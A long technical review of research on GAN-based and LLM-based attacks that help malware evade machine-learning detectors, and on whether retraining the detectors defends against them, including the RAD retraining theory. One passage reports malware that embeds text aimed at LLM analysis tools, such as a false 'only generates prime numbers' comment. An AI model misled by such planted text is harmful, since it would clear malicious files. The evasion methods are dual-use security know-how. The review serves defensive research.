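Every detector passed the test against the unchanged attacker but did worse once MalGAN had retrained. Both results agree with Hu and Tan. However, no detection rate fell to zero, and the *k*-nearest-neighbours detector still caught most of the malware. It may have benefited from keeping the adversarial examples as reference points, since new outputs that resembled the old ones would be close to programs already labelled as malware.

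These higher rates aren't evidence that the detectors had become robust, because Hoang and colleagues' MalGAN was much weaker from the start. The random forest still detected 31.80% of the malware, compared with 0.19% in the original experiment. Hoang and colleagues had one-ninth as many programs and trained MalGAN for only 20 epochs, half as long as Hu and Tan's version took to bring the detection rate close to zero. They then retrained it for five.

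The paper's own generator, Mal-D2GAN, trains against a second detector network as well as the substitute. After the same sequence of retraining, the random forest caught only 0.29% of its outputs and the *k*-nearest-neighbours detector caught 14.66%. The comparison with MalGAN isn't exact, because each detector had retrained on the outputs of the generator it was tested against. Still, it suggests that much of the detectors' apparent resistance to MalGAN came from the weakness of the attack.

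Hoang and colleagues say they retrained the detectors five times before the generator adapted, but they publish only one pair of detection rates for each combination of detector and generator. Their results therefore can't show whether the detectors improved from one round to the next.

### Who can adapt faster

According to Hu and Tan, an antivirus vendor has to collect and label many adversarial examples before it can retrain its detector, and the malware spreads in the meantime. Once the vendor releases its update, the attacker can immediately retrain MalGAN, which takes far less time than the first training did. The new malware then goes undetected until the vendor has collected enough of it to retrain again. Hu and Tan conclude from their ten rounds that machine-learning detectors "can hardly work in this case".

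A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose the vendor needs *V* days to collect examples and retrain, while the attacker needs *A* days to retrain the generator. If each side starts as soon as the other has finished, the attacker's malware goes undetected for this share of the time:

$$\frac{V}{V+A}$$

If *V* is 30 days and *A* is a few minutes, the share is almost 100%. If the attacker also needs 30 days, it drops to 50%. Hu and Tan measured the attacker's time only in epochs and didn't measure the vendor's, so their experiment doesn't give a value for *A* or *V*.

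The time an attacker needs depends largely on access to the detector's verdicts. With shared data, one epoch requires about 108,000 verdicts, one for each program in the attacker's training data. Hu and Tan assume that an attacker can get a copy of the updated detector. If each verdict took a thousandth of a second on the attacker's own computer, the verdicts for one epoch would take less than two minutes.

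An attacker without a copy of the detector might have to send every program to the vendor's servers. At a limit of 1,000 verdicts a day, the same epoch would take 108 days. With *V* still at 30 days, the malware would go undetected only about 22% of the time. The daily limit and the processing time are invented, but they show how the same generator can be much faster or much slower than the vendor.

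Hu and Tan note that vendors usually build detectors into antivirus software or host them in the cloud. Their assumption suits a detector that runs entirely on the customer's computer, where the attacker can test programs without the vendor noticing, but it is much less convincing for a hosted detector. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* notes that most malware detectors limit queries, and that attacks relying on many queries are likely to attract attention. The attack it proposes needs only one query.

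An attacker who submits thousands of closely related programs to a hosted service also gives the vendor many of the examples it would otherwise have to find. A real detector takes files as input, so the attacker has to build a file for each altered vector, although the file doesn't have to run properly to get a verdict from static analysis.

The vendor can also save time by training its own version of MalGAN on known malware, which is already correctly labeled, and retraining the detector before any criminal uses the attack. This removes much of the delay in Hu and Tan's argument, but it helps only if the vendor's generator produces examples similar to the attacker's, or if repeated retraining makes the detector harder to evade in general. In Hu and Tan's experiment, the forest was just as easy to evade after the tenth round as after the first, so running the same ten rounds privately wouldn't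 have helped.

Speed therefore determines how long each side keeps its advantage, but not whether the cycle has to continue. If enough retraining produced a detector that the generator could no longer evade, the vendor could do that retraining before release, and the attacker's speed would no longer matter.

### Evidence from real attacks

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe criminals training a generator like MalGAN to choose features for their malware. Security companies do describe attackers using AI in many other ways. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that government-backed groups used language models to research targets, write phishing messages and help with programming.

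The report describes HONESTCUE, a malware program that asks Google's Gemini model for code that downloads and runs further malware. Google found that a single user had submitted many slightly different samples of it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Google suspects that the developer may have been testing which versions antivirus software would detect. MalGAN also learns from verdicts on altered malware, but a developer can make small changes and check the results without training a neural network.

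*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes another way to add harmless-looking content. Some malware now contains plain text addressed to the language models that help analysts examine suspicious files. One early example was a comment stating that the program only generated prime numbers. The comment did not change what the program did.

Fetterman traced such techniques across 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective ones influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Like an addition-only attack, they leave the malicious code intact, but people can write the text by hand and copy it from one program to another. Fetterman found the prime-number comment word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four attackers.

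McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 malware samples that involved AI, including programs written by language models and programs that used AI agents while running. Only 12 of them appeared on computers belonging to customers of Palo Alto Networks, the security company where McBroom's team works. McBroom concludes that the AI component "does not evade detection" and that existing methods catch these programs as they catch other malware.

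This is good evidence that malware with a visible AI component was still rare on those computers, but much weaker evidence about whether attackers were using generators like MalGAN. A generator runs on the attacker's computer before the malware spreads. The finished program contains some extra imports but no neural network, and an analyst who noticed the imports might be unable to tell whether a person, a simple script or a trained generator had chosen them.

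Attackers may also have little reason to use MalGAN. It requires the detector's feature list, a large collection of programs and many verdicts, and it attacks only one part of a security product that may also monitor programs as they run. Automation could reduce some of this work. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (November 2026) describes attackers moving towards autonomous attacks, and an AI agent could in principle alter malware, check the verdicts and try again without human help. For now, the case for MalGAN as a practical threat rests on laboratory experiments.

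## Later GAN studies, with and without a retrained generator

Several research groups have since built new generators and retrained detectors on the generators' outputs. Two also retrained the generator afterwards, as Hu and Tan did in their ten rounds. The others tested the retrained detector only on attacks that had not been adapted to it.

### Android malware after five retrainings

In *AAGAN*, Doan, Nghi and colleagues (2024) attacked Android malware detectors with a GAN that changes features from an app's manifest. The altered malware reversed existing detectors' verdicts in 99% of cases. They then alternated between generating new examples and retraining their own detection system on them. After five retrainings, AAGAN still evaded the system 89% of the time, a result they call surprising.

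The detector therefore caught about 11% of the altered malware, up from about 1%. Some of that gain may not come from retraining, because the 99% refers to attacks on state-of-the-art detection algorithms and the 89% to attacks on the researchers' own system. Two figures also can't show whether the detector would keep improving. It could have gained two percentage points in each of the five rounds, in which case more retraining might eventually stop the attack, or ten points in the first round and nothing afterwards, in which case it would not.

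Pierazzi and colleagues' objection to Grosse and colleagues' manifest additions, that a defender could strip them out, may apply here too.

### Two detectors to train one generator

Hoang and colleagues ran a similar test on Windows malware with Mal-D2GAN, whose generator learns from two networks instead of one. The first is a substitute detector like MalGAN's, which learns to copy the black-box detector's verdicts. The second, which they call the additional detector, has the same structure but trains on fixed labels instead, with benign programs always labelled benign and the generator's outputs always labelled malware.

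The additional detector works much like the discriminator in an ordinary GAN. When the generator alters a program so that the black box passes it, the substitute learns to classify the altered vector as benign, and training against the substitute then does little to change the vector further. The additional detector still learns to classify it as malware, so the generator has to make it look more like a real benign program, as far as it can by only adding features.

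Hoang and colleagues train the two networks on a weighted sum of their losses:

$$L_D = \alpha L_{D_1} + (1-\alpha)L_{D_2}$$

*L*<sub>*D*₁</sub> is the substitute's loss, *L*<sub>*D*₂</sub> is the additional detector's, and α was 0.5, so the two losses counted equally. The generator's loss combines the outputs of both networks, but Hoang and colleagues don't specify how.

The two networks receive different labels for an altered sample only when the black box misses it. Just after a successful retraining, the black box flags all of the generator's outputs, so both networks learn the same label for them. The additional detector should therefore add little information at first, and more once the black box misses some samples.

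### Squared errors instead of logarithms

Mal-D2GAN also replaces MalGAN's logarithmic losses with squared errors. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) introduced this change for generating images, with the aim of making training more stable. The substitute's loss becomes:

$$L_{D_1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in BB_{\text{benign}}}\big[D_1(x)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in BB_{\text{malware}}}\big[(D_1(x)-1)^2\big]$$

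A vector that the black box flagged contributes 0.005 if the substitute gives it a malware probability of 0.9, and 0.405 if the substitute gives it 0.1. The generator minimises half the squared malware probability of its outputs:

$$L_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{m,z}\big[D(G(m,z))^2\big]$$

Both detector networks end in a sigmoid. For one such network, the gradient that trains the generator, taken with respect to the sigmoid's input, is 1 − *D* under MalGAN's loss and *D*²(1 − *D*) under the squared loss.

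| Malware probability *D* | Gradient, MalGAN's loss | Gradient, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.147 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.0004 |

The squared loss has its largest gradients on samples near the decision boundary and very small ones on samples that already look benign, where the gradients of MalGAN's loss remain large. Both losses have gradients close to zero on samples that the network classifies as malware with high confidence, so the squared loss does not help with those.

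In *LSGAN-AT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021) measured how much the loss matters by combining each loss with two network designs, MalGAN's and a deeper one of their own. The table shows the share of altered malware that four of their seven detectors caught.

| Detector | MalGAN's networks, log loss | MalGAN's networks, squared loss | Deeper networks, log loss | Deeper networks, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
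| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.50% | 2.19% | 1.46% | 1.09% |
| Support vector machine | 65.69% | 52.92% | 35.40% | 28.47% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 73.72% | 44.16% | 18.25% | 20.07% |
| Gradient boosting | 10.22% | 22.26% | 2.19% | 2.55% |

With MalGAN's networks, the squared loss strengthened the attack against six of the seven detectors. With the deeper networks, the choice of loss changed the detection rate by less than two percentage points for every detector except the support vector machine. Wang and colleagues conclude that their generator's network design contributed more to its performance than its loss did.

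This matters for Mal-D2GAN because its generator has the same layout as theirs, with three hidden layers of 256 units, whereas MalGAN has one. Hoang and colleagues credit the additional detector with Mal-D2GAN's success, but they report results only for α = 0.5. Training with α set to 1, and with the additional detector left out of the generator's loss, would have shown how well the same generator performs without it.

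### Three generators against five retrained detectors

Hoang and colleagues compared Mal-D2GAN with MalGAN and with Mal-LSGAN, a least-squares generator that Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021) proposed. They retrained five types of detector separately on each generator's outputs, and every retrained detector caught all of that generator's outputs. Then they retrained the generators. The table shows the detection rates in the first attack, on test data, and after both detectors and generators had been retrained.

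| Detector | Mal-D2GAN, first attack | Mal-D2GAN, retrained | Mal-LSGAN, first attack | Mal-LSGAN, retrained | MalGAN, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.38% | 0.29% | 20.59% | 100% | 16.96% |
| Decision tree | 0.10% | 0.88% | 1.20% | 20.07% | 36.90% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00% | 0.00% | 13.99% | 14.37% | 20.72% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.18% | 0.00% | 14.07% | 100% | 43.61% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 0.16% | 14.66% | 0.95% | 11.14% | 87.29% |

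Retraining noticeably improved only one of the five detectors against Mal-D2GAN. That detector, *k*-nearest neighbours, still missed more than 85% of the altered malware. Against Mal-LSGAN, however, the random forest and gradient boosting detectors seem to have become impossible to evade. After retraining, they caught all of the altered malware, though both had missed about four fifths or more of it in the first attack.

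The detectors ranked differently against the three generators. The *k*-nearest-neighbours detector did best against MalGAN and worst against Mal-LSGAN, while the random forest did worst against MalGAN and tied for first against Mal-LSGAN. This suggests that robustness does not depend only on the type of detector. The different retraining data may explain part of the variation, but the generators themselves probably explain a good deal of it.

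### A robust detector or a weak attacker

A retrained detector can keep a high detection rate because few evasive vectors remain, or because the generator failed to find them. Let *R*\*(*f*) be the share of malware samples for which detector *f* flags every vector in the reachable set. No addition-only attack can get these samples past the detector. If *R*<sub>*a*</sub>(*f*) is the detection rate that an experiment measures with attacker *a*, then:

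$$R^*(f) \le \min_a R_a(f)$$

An attack always fails on samples that cannot evade the detector, so the measured detection rate is an upper limit on the share of such samples. Testing more attacks can lower this limit but not raise it. When Mal-D2GAN attacked the forest that had been retrained on its outputs, the limit was 0.29% of the malware. Mal-LSGAN's result gives a limit of 100%, which adds no information about the true share.

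Mal-LSGAN appears to have failed to learn, since its 100% detection rate is exactly what an unchanged generator would have produced. When a detector flags every altered sample, the substitute can become so confident that the generator's gradient almost disappears and training stalls. MalGAN's loss has the same weakness, but MalGAN still evaded its own retrained forest. Different starting weights alone might have changed Mal-LSGAN's result.

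Mal-LSGAN had also performed poorly in the first attack. The random forest, logistic regression, the support vector machine and the multi-layer perceptron each caught between 19.7% and 21.1% of its outputs. These detectors work in quite different ways, so the similar rates may reflect a group of samples that the generator never learned to alter. A neural network can easily copy logistic regression, and MalGAN reduced logistic regression's detection rate to 0.43% in the same experiment.

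Weak copies of MalGAN are a wider problem in this research. Hu and Tan's original reduced the detection rate of their multi-layer perceptron to 0.00%. The detection rate was 37.15% with Hoang and colleagues' version and 36.50% with Wang and colleagues' version. A new generator that outperforms one of these copies may be no better than the 2017 original, and a detector that withstands one has passed a fairly easy test.

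Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. If each program is counted once per epoch, Hoang and colleagues' first training used 320,000 program presentations, while Hu and Tan's generator needed roughly 4.3 million to bring the detection rate close to zero. The gap was much smaller in retraining. Five epochs of Hoang and colleagues' data come to 80,000 presentations, and one epoch of Hu and Tan's came to about 108,000 if they used the same data as before. But Hu and Tan's generator had already learned to evade detection almost completely before retraining.

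It is also unclear how many times Hoang and colleagues repeated the cycle. They report "5 epochs for retraining", say they retrained the black-box detector "5 times", and describe Mal-LSGAN's results as following "5 rounds of retraining". The five epochs must refer to the neural networks, because none of the five detectors trains in epochs. The other two descriptions could mean five full rounds against an adapting generator, or five retrainings of the detector before the generator adapted once. Mal-D2GAN's success would resemble Hu and Tan's result over ten rounds if the first reading is right, but would be evidence about only one round if the second is.

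Extra runs could have shown whether the retrained forest was robust to Mal-LSGAN or resisted it by chance. One run would train Mal-LSGAN against the original forest for five epochs. If it failed there too, five epochs would be too few to test any detector. Another would train Mal-D2GAN against the retrained forest. Longer training from several sets of starting weights would also help, especially because Hu and Tan found that the detection rate fluctuated during training.

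### A detector that failed the easier test

Wang and colleagues used their generator for defence as well as attack. They trained a neural network on benign programs, ordinary malware and altered malware, and tested it on altered malware from the test set. The generator had learned to evade a different detector, and they don't report training it against the new one.

Even so, the new detector caught only 65.33% of the altered malware, compared with 97.03% of ordinary malware. They also trained one detector on MalGAN's outputs and another with TRADES, a method from image recognition that penalises a model when small changes to its input change its output. They tested each detector against three attacks, including PGD, which alters a sample in repeated small steps along the gradient.

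| Detector's training | Caught from Wang and colleagues' generator | Caught from MalGAN | Caught from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' generator | 65.33% | 52.20% | 69.45% |
| MalGAN | 40.88% | 51.46% | 64.89% |
| TRADES | 51.75% | 51.90% | 68.50% |

The detector that had trained on MalGAN's outputs was no better at catching them than the other two, and it still missed many of them even though the generator had not changed. By contrast, the retrained tree-based detectors of Hu and Tan and of Hoang and colleagues caught everything from an unchanged generator.

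The 65.33% is probably an overestimate too. Wang and colleagues tried five feature lists and chose the one with 128 API functions partly because it gave the best detection rate. That rate is identical to the final test result, which suggests they chose the list using the test data. With 265 functions, the detection rate was only 38.32%.

The data were also limited. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 274 malware samples, where 65.33% would be 179 samples. Wang and colleagues say their benign programs came from AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, yet the most important features in their list are Windows functions. If the malware and benign programs came from different systems, a detector could partly have learned to tell the systems apart. Wang and colleagues don't report how many benign programs the retrained detector wrongly flagged.

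### A graph detector with an unclear test set

Some Android detectors represent an app as a graph instead of a list of features. In *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025), Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues used API functions as the nodes and joined two functions with an edge if they appeared in the same block of code. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, turned each app's graph into 32 numbers. One detector classified apps from these numbers alone, and another also used permissions and intents, the declarations through which an app requests access to data and responds to events.

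Their generator, VGAE-MalGAN, adds nodes and edges to a malware graph. A logical AND keeps a new edge only if some app in the training data contains it, and a logical OR restores every edge of the original malware. The attack therefore only adds to the relationships between functions, but its output is a graph, not a working app.

The table shows detection rates on two collections of Android apps. The attacker had access to the full dataset and received the detector's verdicts.

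| Dataset | Detector | Before attack | Under attack | Published rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Graph only | 79.91% | 52.50% | 70.96% |
| Drebin | Graph, permissions and intents | 91.08% | 65.64% | 91.01% |
| CICMalDroid | Graph only | 97.23% | 11.33% | 96.44% |
| CICMalDroid | Graph, permissions and intents | 98.60% | 47.72% | 98.46% |

Permissions and intents helped under attack, as one would expect given that VGAE-MalGAN changes only the graph. An attacker with only 30% of the CICMalDroid dataset still reduced the graph-only detector's rate to 30.1%.

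Yumlembam and colleagues conclude that retraining made the detectors more resilient. Their results would support this if the last column referred to altered malware, but they don't say which malware they tested. They compare the retrained detectors' scores with scores on ordinary apps, so the test may have used ordinary apps again.

The published accuracy, precision and detection rates imply that about 10% of the Drebin test apps and 77% of the CICMalDroid test apps were malware, the same proportions as in the original datasets. Adding one altered copy of every malware sample would have raised the Drebin share to about 18%. The researchers therefore seem to have tested either the original malware or altered versions of it, but not both.

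If they tested altered malware, the retrained detectors did very well against an unchanged generator. If they tested ordinary malware, the last column contains no evidence about the attack, and retraining lowered the graph-only detector's rate on Drebin by about nine percentage points. They do not report training VGAE-MalGAN again in either case. The paper first came out in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2022, so the results are older than the 2025 date suggests.

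### Training on two attacks together

Rafiq, Aslam and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation on Fragility of Machine Learning Classifiers in Android Malware Detection*, tested whether a detector that learns from one attack can stop a different one. They represented 5,560 malicious and 5,600 benign Android apps by 315 API features and trained six types of detector.

Their first attack ranks the 20 features most typical of benign apps and adds them to malware in a fixed order. It had a 100% success rate against the linear detectors, sometimes with four or fewer additions. The decision tree was the hardest to evade, with a success rate of 44.82%.

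Their second attack uses a GAN that is very different from MalGAN. The generator starts from random numbers alone and produces complete feature vectors that resemble malware. It does not alter a particular malicious app, and it may leave out features that such an app needs. During training, its discriminator compares the outputs with real malware instead of learning a target detector's classifications. When a detector classifies one of these vectors as benign, the attacker has not necessarily hidden any malware, because the vector may not correspond to any malicious program.

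Retraining on one attack gave uneven protection against the other. In the table, the linear detectors are the support vector machine, logistic regression and the perceptron. The tree-based detectors are the decision tree, the random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

| Retrained on | Attacked with | Success against linear detectors | Success against tree-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
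| Fixed additions | GAN outputs | At most 11.15% | More than 82% |
| GAN outputs | Fixed additions | More than 85% | At most 17.85% |
| Both | Either attack | At most 0.51% | At most 0.51% |

Rafiq and colleagues call the combined training TrickDroid. Their results support keeping examples of old attacks when new ones arrive, since detectors trained on only one attack often failed badly against the other. The 0.51% still comes from attacks that the detectors had trained on, and Rafiq and colleagues don't report retraining the generator or choosing a new set of features to add.

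The fixed attack would be easy to update. It always adds features from the same list of 20, in the same order, so the first altered copy of an app has one added feature, the second has two, and so on. Retraining can therefore teach a linear detector to stop treating those features as evidence of benign software. An attacker could then rank the remaining 295 features by their weights in the retrained detector and add the most useful ones. Repeating the experiment this way would not require a generator.

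The training data raise another doubt because about 95% of the examples were malware. Rafiq and colleagues added 20 altered copies of every malicious app, or 111,200 examples, but kept only 5,600 benign apps. A detector that flagged every app would have been right about 95% of the time in training and would have had a 0% evasion rate in both tests. The six detectors may not have done this, but Rafiq and colleagues don't report false alarms after retraining, so their results can't rule it out.

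### Features chosen by a language model

In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025), Lan and Nait-Abdesselam replaced the generator with two large language models. Their system, LAMLAD, gives the first model a malicious app's feature list and asks it to add one feature. The second model, which isn't told about the change, classifies the app and explains its verdict. If the verdict is malicious, the first model reads the explanation and either adds another feature or replaces the last one it added. Both models can use Android documentation that the system retrieves.

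LAMLAD is also an addition-only attack, since it never removes an original feature. It chooses features without querying the target detector. Its second language model takes the place of MalGAN's substitute detector, but relies on general knowledge and documentation instead of training on the target's classifications.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tested combinations of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a dataset of 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. With Gemini in both roles, 96.68% to 97.52% of the malware that three detectors had previously caught evaded them. The four combinations averaged 2.62 to 4.41 attempts per app. Each attempt leaves at most one more feature in place, so the typical app gained only a few features, whereas MalGAN added hundreds in some experiments.

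For the defence, they added 200 altered samples to the training data, 50 from each of the four combinations. They report that the attack success rate fell by an average of 31.42% for a support vector machine and 32.86% for a neural network. For gradient-boosted trees, the reductions ranged from 40.27% to 47.99%.

Before retraining, the four combinations had an average success rate of about 94% against the support vector machine and 95% against the neural network. After retraining, between 62% and 65% of the altered malware still evaded both detectors, whether the reductions are percentage points or proportions of the original rate. The gradient-boosted trees missed about half.

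One likely reason is that there were so few examples, since 200 samples are little more than 1% of the roughly 16,000 malicious apps in the training data. Another may be that each example had few added features. The few that a language model picks for one particular app leave much less of a common pattern to learn than the hundred that a generator adds.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam didn't adapt LAMLAD to the retrained detectors, so the language models judged apps as before and their choices couldn't reflect the new training. An attacker with access to the retrained detector could pass its results to the first model and rerun that model whenever the detector flagged an app. Even without this feedback, LAMLAD evaded most of the retrained detectors more than half the time.

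## What theory says about repeated retraining

Hu and Tan's forest caught almost none of the examples from each retrained generator, while other detectors became hard to evade after a few rounds. The theory in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) allows for both outcomes. The paper proves a guarantee for repeated retraining that holds if the defender keeps every adversarial example and continues until the attack finds no new ones.

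### Retraining until the attack finds nothing new

Their algorithm, RAD, works with any learning method and any attack that takes a detector and a malicious sample and returns an altered sample. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the detector on the original data and all the adversarial examples collected so far.
2. Run the attack against this detector on every malware sample in the training data.
3. Add each altered vector that the attack has not already produced from the same sample, labelled as malware.
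4. Return to step 1, unless step 3 added nothing.

With binary features, the algorithm must stop because every round except the last adds at least one new vector, and the number of possible vectors is finite. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

RAD may stop while the attack still works. If the detector keeps labelling a vector as benign even after training on it as malware, the attack can return that vector again, and step 3 has nothing new to add.

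### The proof

The defender wants a low adversarial risk, which is the detector's total loss when every malware sample has been through the attack. Let β stand for the detector's parameters, ℓ for the loss on one sample and *O*(β, *x*) for the vector that the attack returns for malware *x*. Leaving out a penalty for large parameters, which doesn't affect the argument, the adversarial risk is:

$$L_A(\beta)=\sum_{\text{benign } x}\ell(\beta,x)+\sum_{\text{malware } x}\ell\big(\beta,O(\beta,x)\big)$$

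This is hard to minimise directly because the attack's answer changes whenever β changes. RAD minimises the ordinary training loss *L*<sub>*N*</sub> instead, which covers the original data and all the collected examples. When it stops with parameters β̂, two inequalities hold:

$$L_N(\hat\beta)\;\ge\;L_A(\hat\beta)\;\ge\;\min_\beta L_A(\beta)$$

The first inequality holds because every vector the attack returns against the final detector is already in the training data. The training loss therefore includes the loss on those vectors, and its other terms can only make it larger. The second holds because no detector can have a lower adversarial risk than the best one. Li and colleagues state the result as an upper bound on the best achievable risk, but the first inequality is more useful to a defender because it concerns the detector that RAD produced. If that detector fits its training data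 almost perfectly, the attack must fail on almost all of the training malware.

The guarantee doesn't extend to new malware, which the detector may handle worse. It also sets no useful limit on the number of rounds.

### Keeping the old examples

In the earlier four-feature example, all malware has feature *a* and the attacker can add *b*, *c* or *d*. The defender discarded the old adversarial examples after each attack, and the detector went back and forth between two rules. The next table shows the training errors if the defender keeps those examples, with the lowest error in each row in bold.

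| Training data | Excuse programs with *b* | Excuse programs with *c* | Excuse programs with *d* | Excuse none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **50** | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 examples of *a* + *b* added | 150 | **60** | 70 | 90 |
| 100 examples of *a* + *c* also added | 150 | 160 | **70** | 90 |
| 100 examples of *a* + *d* also added | 150 | 160 | 170 | **90** |

The attacker succeeds three times and then has nothing left to try. A more flexible detector, which could give each combination of features its own label, might need more rounds to stop the attacker. From *a* alone the attacker can reach eight vectors, which are *a* itself and seven altered versions. If the defender keeps every example and the detector always fits them, each successful round rules out at least one of the seven, so the attacker can succeed in at most seven rounds.

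Li and colleagues warn in a footnote that the bound fails if the defender removes old examples or gives them less weight, for instance to restore the original balance of malicious and benign samples. After the second attack, for example, the discarding defender returns to excusing programs with *b* and has a training loss of 50 errors. The attacker then adds *b* to all 100 malware samples, which raises the total to 150 errors. The best possible rule makes 90 errors under attack, so the training loss of 50 isn't an upper bound on either the defender's own errors under attack or those of the best rule.

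Jurečková and colleagues kept the examples from all earlier rounds when they retrained their random forests, which became very hard to evade. The average number of queries per successful evasion rose by up to two orders of magnitude. Their procedure is close to RAD, except that they chose the number of rounds by experiment. Their results fit the theory, but they didn't run a version that discarded old examples, and their attack and features differed from Hu and Tan's, so we can't tell how much of their success came from keeping the examples.

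### When malware looks exactly like a benign program

The defender in the table stops the attacker by flagging all 90 benign programs. Each successful attack gave the malware the same vector as some benign programs, and a detector whose only input is the vector must give the malware and those programs the same label.

The label it assigns depends on the sample counts. Suppose there are five malware samples instead of 100. After the first attack, labeling programs with *b* benign produces 55 errors, which is still fewer than the 60 produced by labeling programs with *c* benign. The detector doesn't change, so the attack returns the same five vectors, and RAD stops with all the malware evading detection. The guarantee still holds, since 55 is the lowest achievable adversarial risk, but it covers only total errors, and here the detector minimizes that total by missing every malicious program.

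A defender can change this by penalizing missed malware more than false alarms, but retraining can't separate two identical vectors. The defender would need another feature that distinguishes the programs, ideally one that the attacker can't easily change.

Under an addition-only attack, malware can copy a benign program's vector exactly if the benign program has all of the malware's features. This is easier for malware with few features. If benign programs imported each function independently with probability one half, about one in 32 would import a given set of five functions, but only about one in a million would import a given set of 20. Real imports aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough illustration.

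### Too many variants to list

The argument behind the attacker's limit of seven successes also applies to a malware sample with 20 of 160 features present, but the limit is then 2<sup>140</sup> − 1, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, which is too large to matter in practice.

Retraining can only work at this scale if one example changes the detector's output on many other vectors. A simple rule can do this. Because the attacker can't remove features, a rule that flags every program containing the malware's original 20 features covers the entire reachable set. Its only false alarms are benign programs that also have all 20. A monotone detector likewise flags every reachable variant of any sample that it flags before the attack.

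Other rules cover much less. A decision tree that flags vectors containing two functions the last generator added misses every vector that doesn't contain both. If the original sample has neither function, those vectors make up three quarters of its reachable set. Ten such rules, each with a different pair, would still miss (3/4)<sup>10</sup> of the set, which is about 6%, or 8 × 10<sup>40</sup> vectors. Hu and Tan's ten rounds could therefore have ended the same way even if they had kept every example.

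### When the attack is only approximate

The proof relies on the attack the defender runs. A real attacker with a better attack may find vectors that RAD never collected. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because finding the best evasion is computationally intractable for many models.

They propose a local search called coordinate greedy. It picks a feature at random, changes it if that helps the attacker, and repeats until the improvements become negligible. Because this can end at a poor solution, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. Let *p*<sub>*L*</sub> be the probability that the search still misses the best solution after *L* starts, and let *B* be the number of malware samples. With probability at least 1 − *p*, the bound holds after adding this allowance to the training loss:

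$$\delta = Bp_L+\frac{\sqrt{(\ln p)^2-8Bp_L\ln p}-\ln p}{2}$$

For 1,000 malware samples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 19 extra errors if the search fails 1% of the time, 126 if it fails 10% and 556 if it fails 50%. Li and colleagues found that *p*<sub>*L*</sub> fell quickly towards zero as they added starting points, for both binary and continuous features.

This calculation suits a search that runs separately on each sample. A generator applies the same weights to every sample, so it is likely to fail on many of them at once. Mal-LSGAN's outputs, for example, never evaded the retrained random forest, although Mal-D2GAN's evaded its own retrained forest almost every time. If a generator's training stalled, RAD would find nothing new and stop, however many evasive vectors remained.

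The attack can also become too weak during retraining. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware attackers that learn by trial and error, notes that a fixed training budget yields fewer adversarial examples as the detector improves. Its researchers therefore trained the attacker longer in later rounds. A defender who kept the budget fixed could conclude that the detector had no weaknesses left when the attacker had simply not been trained long enough to find them.

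Even a perfect search covers only the changes it considers. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) tested Android detectors that had repeatedly retrained on attacks against feature vectors. Against an attack that changed the permission requests in actual apps, those detectors did 17 percentage points worse than a detector that had retrained on that attack. Retraining on altered vectors sometimes made a detector easier to evade than the original. The researchers suggest that such training can bias a detector towards unrealistic examples.

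### Tests on spam and handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested RAD on the Enron emails, a standard collection for spam filtering, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but not on malware. In the experiment closest to malware detection, they represented each email by 2,000 binary features, each recording whether the email contained a certain word. They retrained naive Bayes, logistic regression, support vector machine and neural network classifiers. All four became much harder to evade, though the neural network remained weaker than the others.

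On emails with 30 binary features, RAD was nearly as accurate as an earlier method that minimises adversarial risk directly, and it was much faster. The earlier method couldn't handle many more features than that. In tests on unaltered data, RAD was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was sometimes better, so in these experiments the classifiers didn't become robust by flagging everything.

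Their attacker differed from MalGAN in one crucial respect, because it paid for every change. In the main experiments, changing *n* binary features cost:

$$e^{\lambda\sqrt{n+1}}$$

The penalty rises from 1.1 for no changes to 2.7 for 99 changes when λ = 0.1, and from 2.7 to about 22,000 when λ = 1. The attacker weighs this penalty against the detector's score, so a high λ rules out large changes. MalGAN's loss has no such term. Li and colleagues' results are therefore encouraging for defenders whose attackers must keep changes small, but less informative about an attacker with no such limit.

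In one experiment, Li and Vorobeychik based the attack on a model of how people try to evade a filter. They had built the model with Liyiming Ke in an earlier study, in which participants tried to get ten spam or phishing emails past a filter. Retraining against this model made the filter more robust to the participants' actual emails. The participants had also been much less effective than the automated attacks, which suggests that those attacks overstate the danger from people working by hand.

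According to Hu and Tan, a 2016 comparison of defences for neural networks, also by Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, found retraining robust even against repeated attacks. Hu and Tan's ten rounds of retraining against MalGAN don't contradict that finding, because they retrained a random forest and used a different attack. They also stopped while the attack was still succeeding, so RAD's guarantee did not apply.

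### Why alternating responses can fail to settle

RAD's defender responds to the whole history of attacks. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender who trains only on the latest attack. It proves that the attacker and defender can keep changing their strategies forever even though a stable outcome exists.

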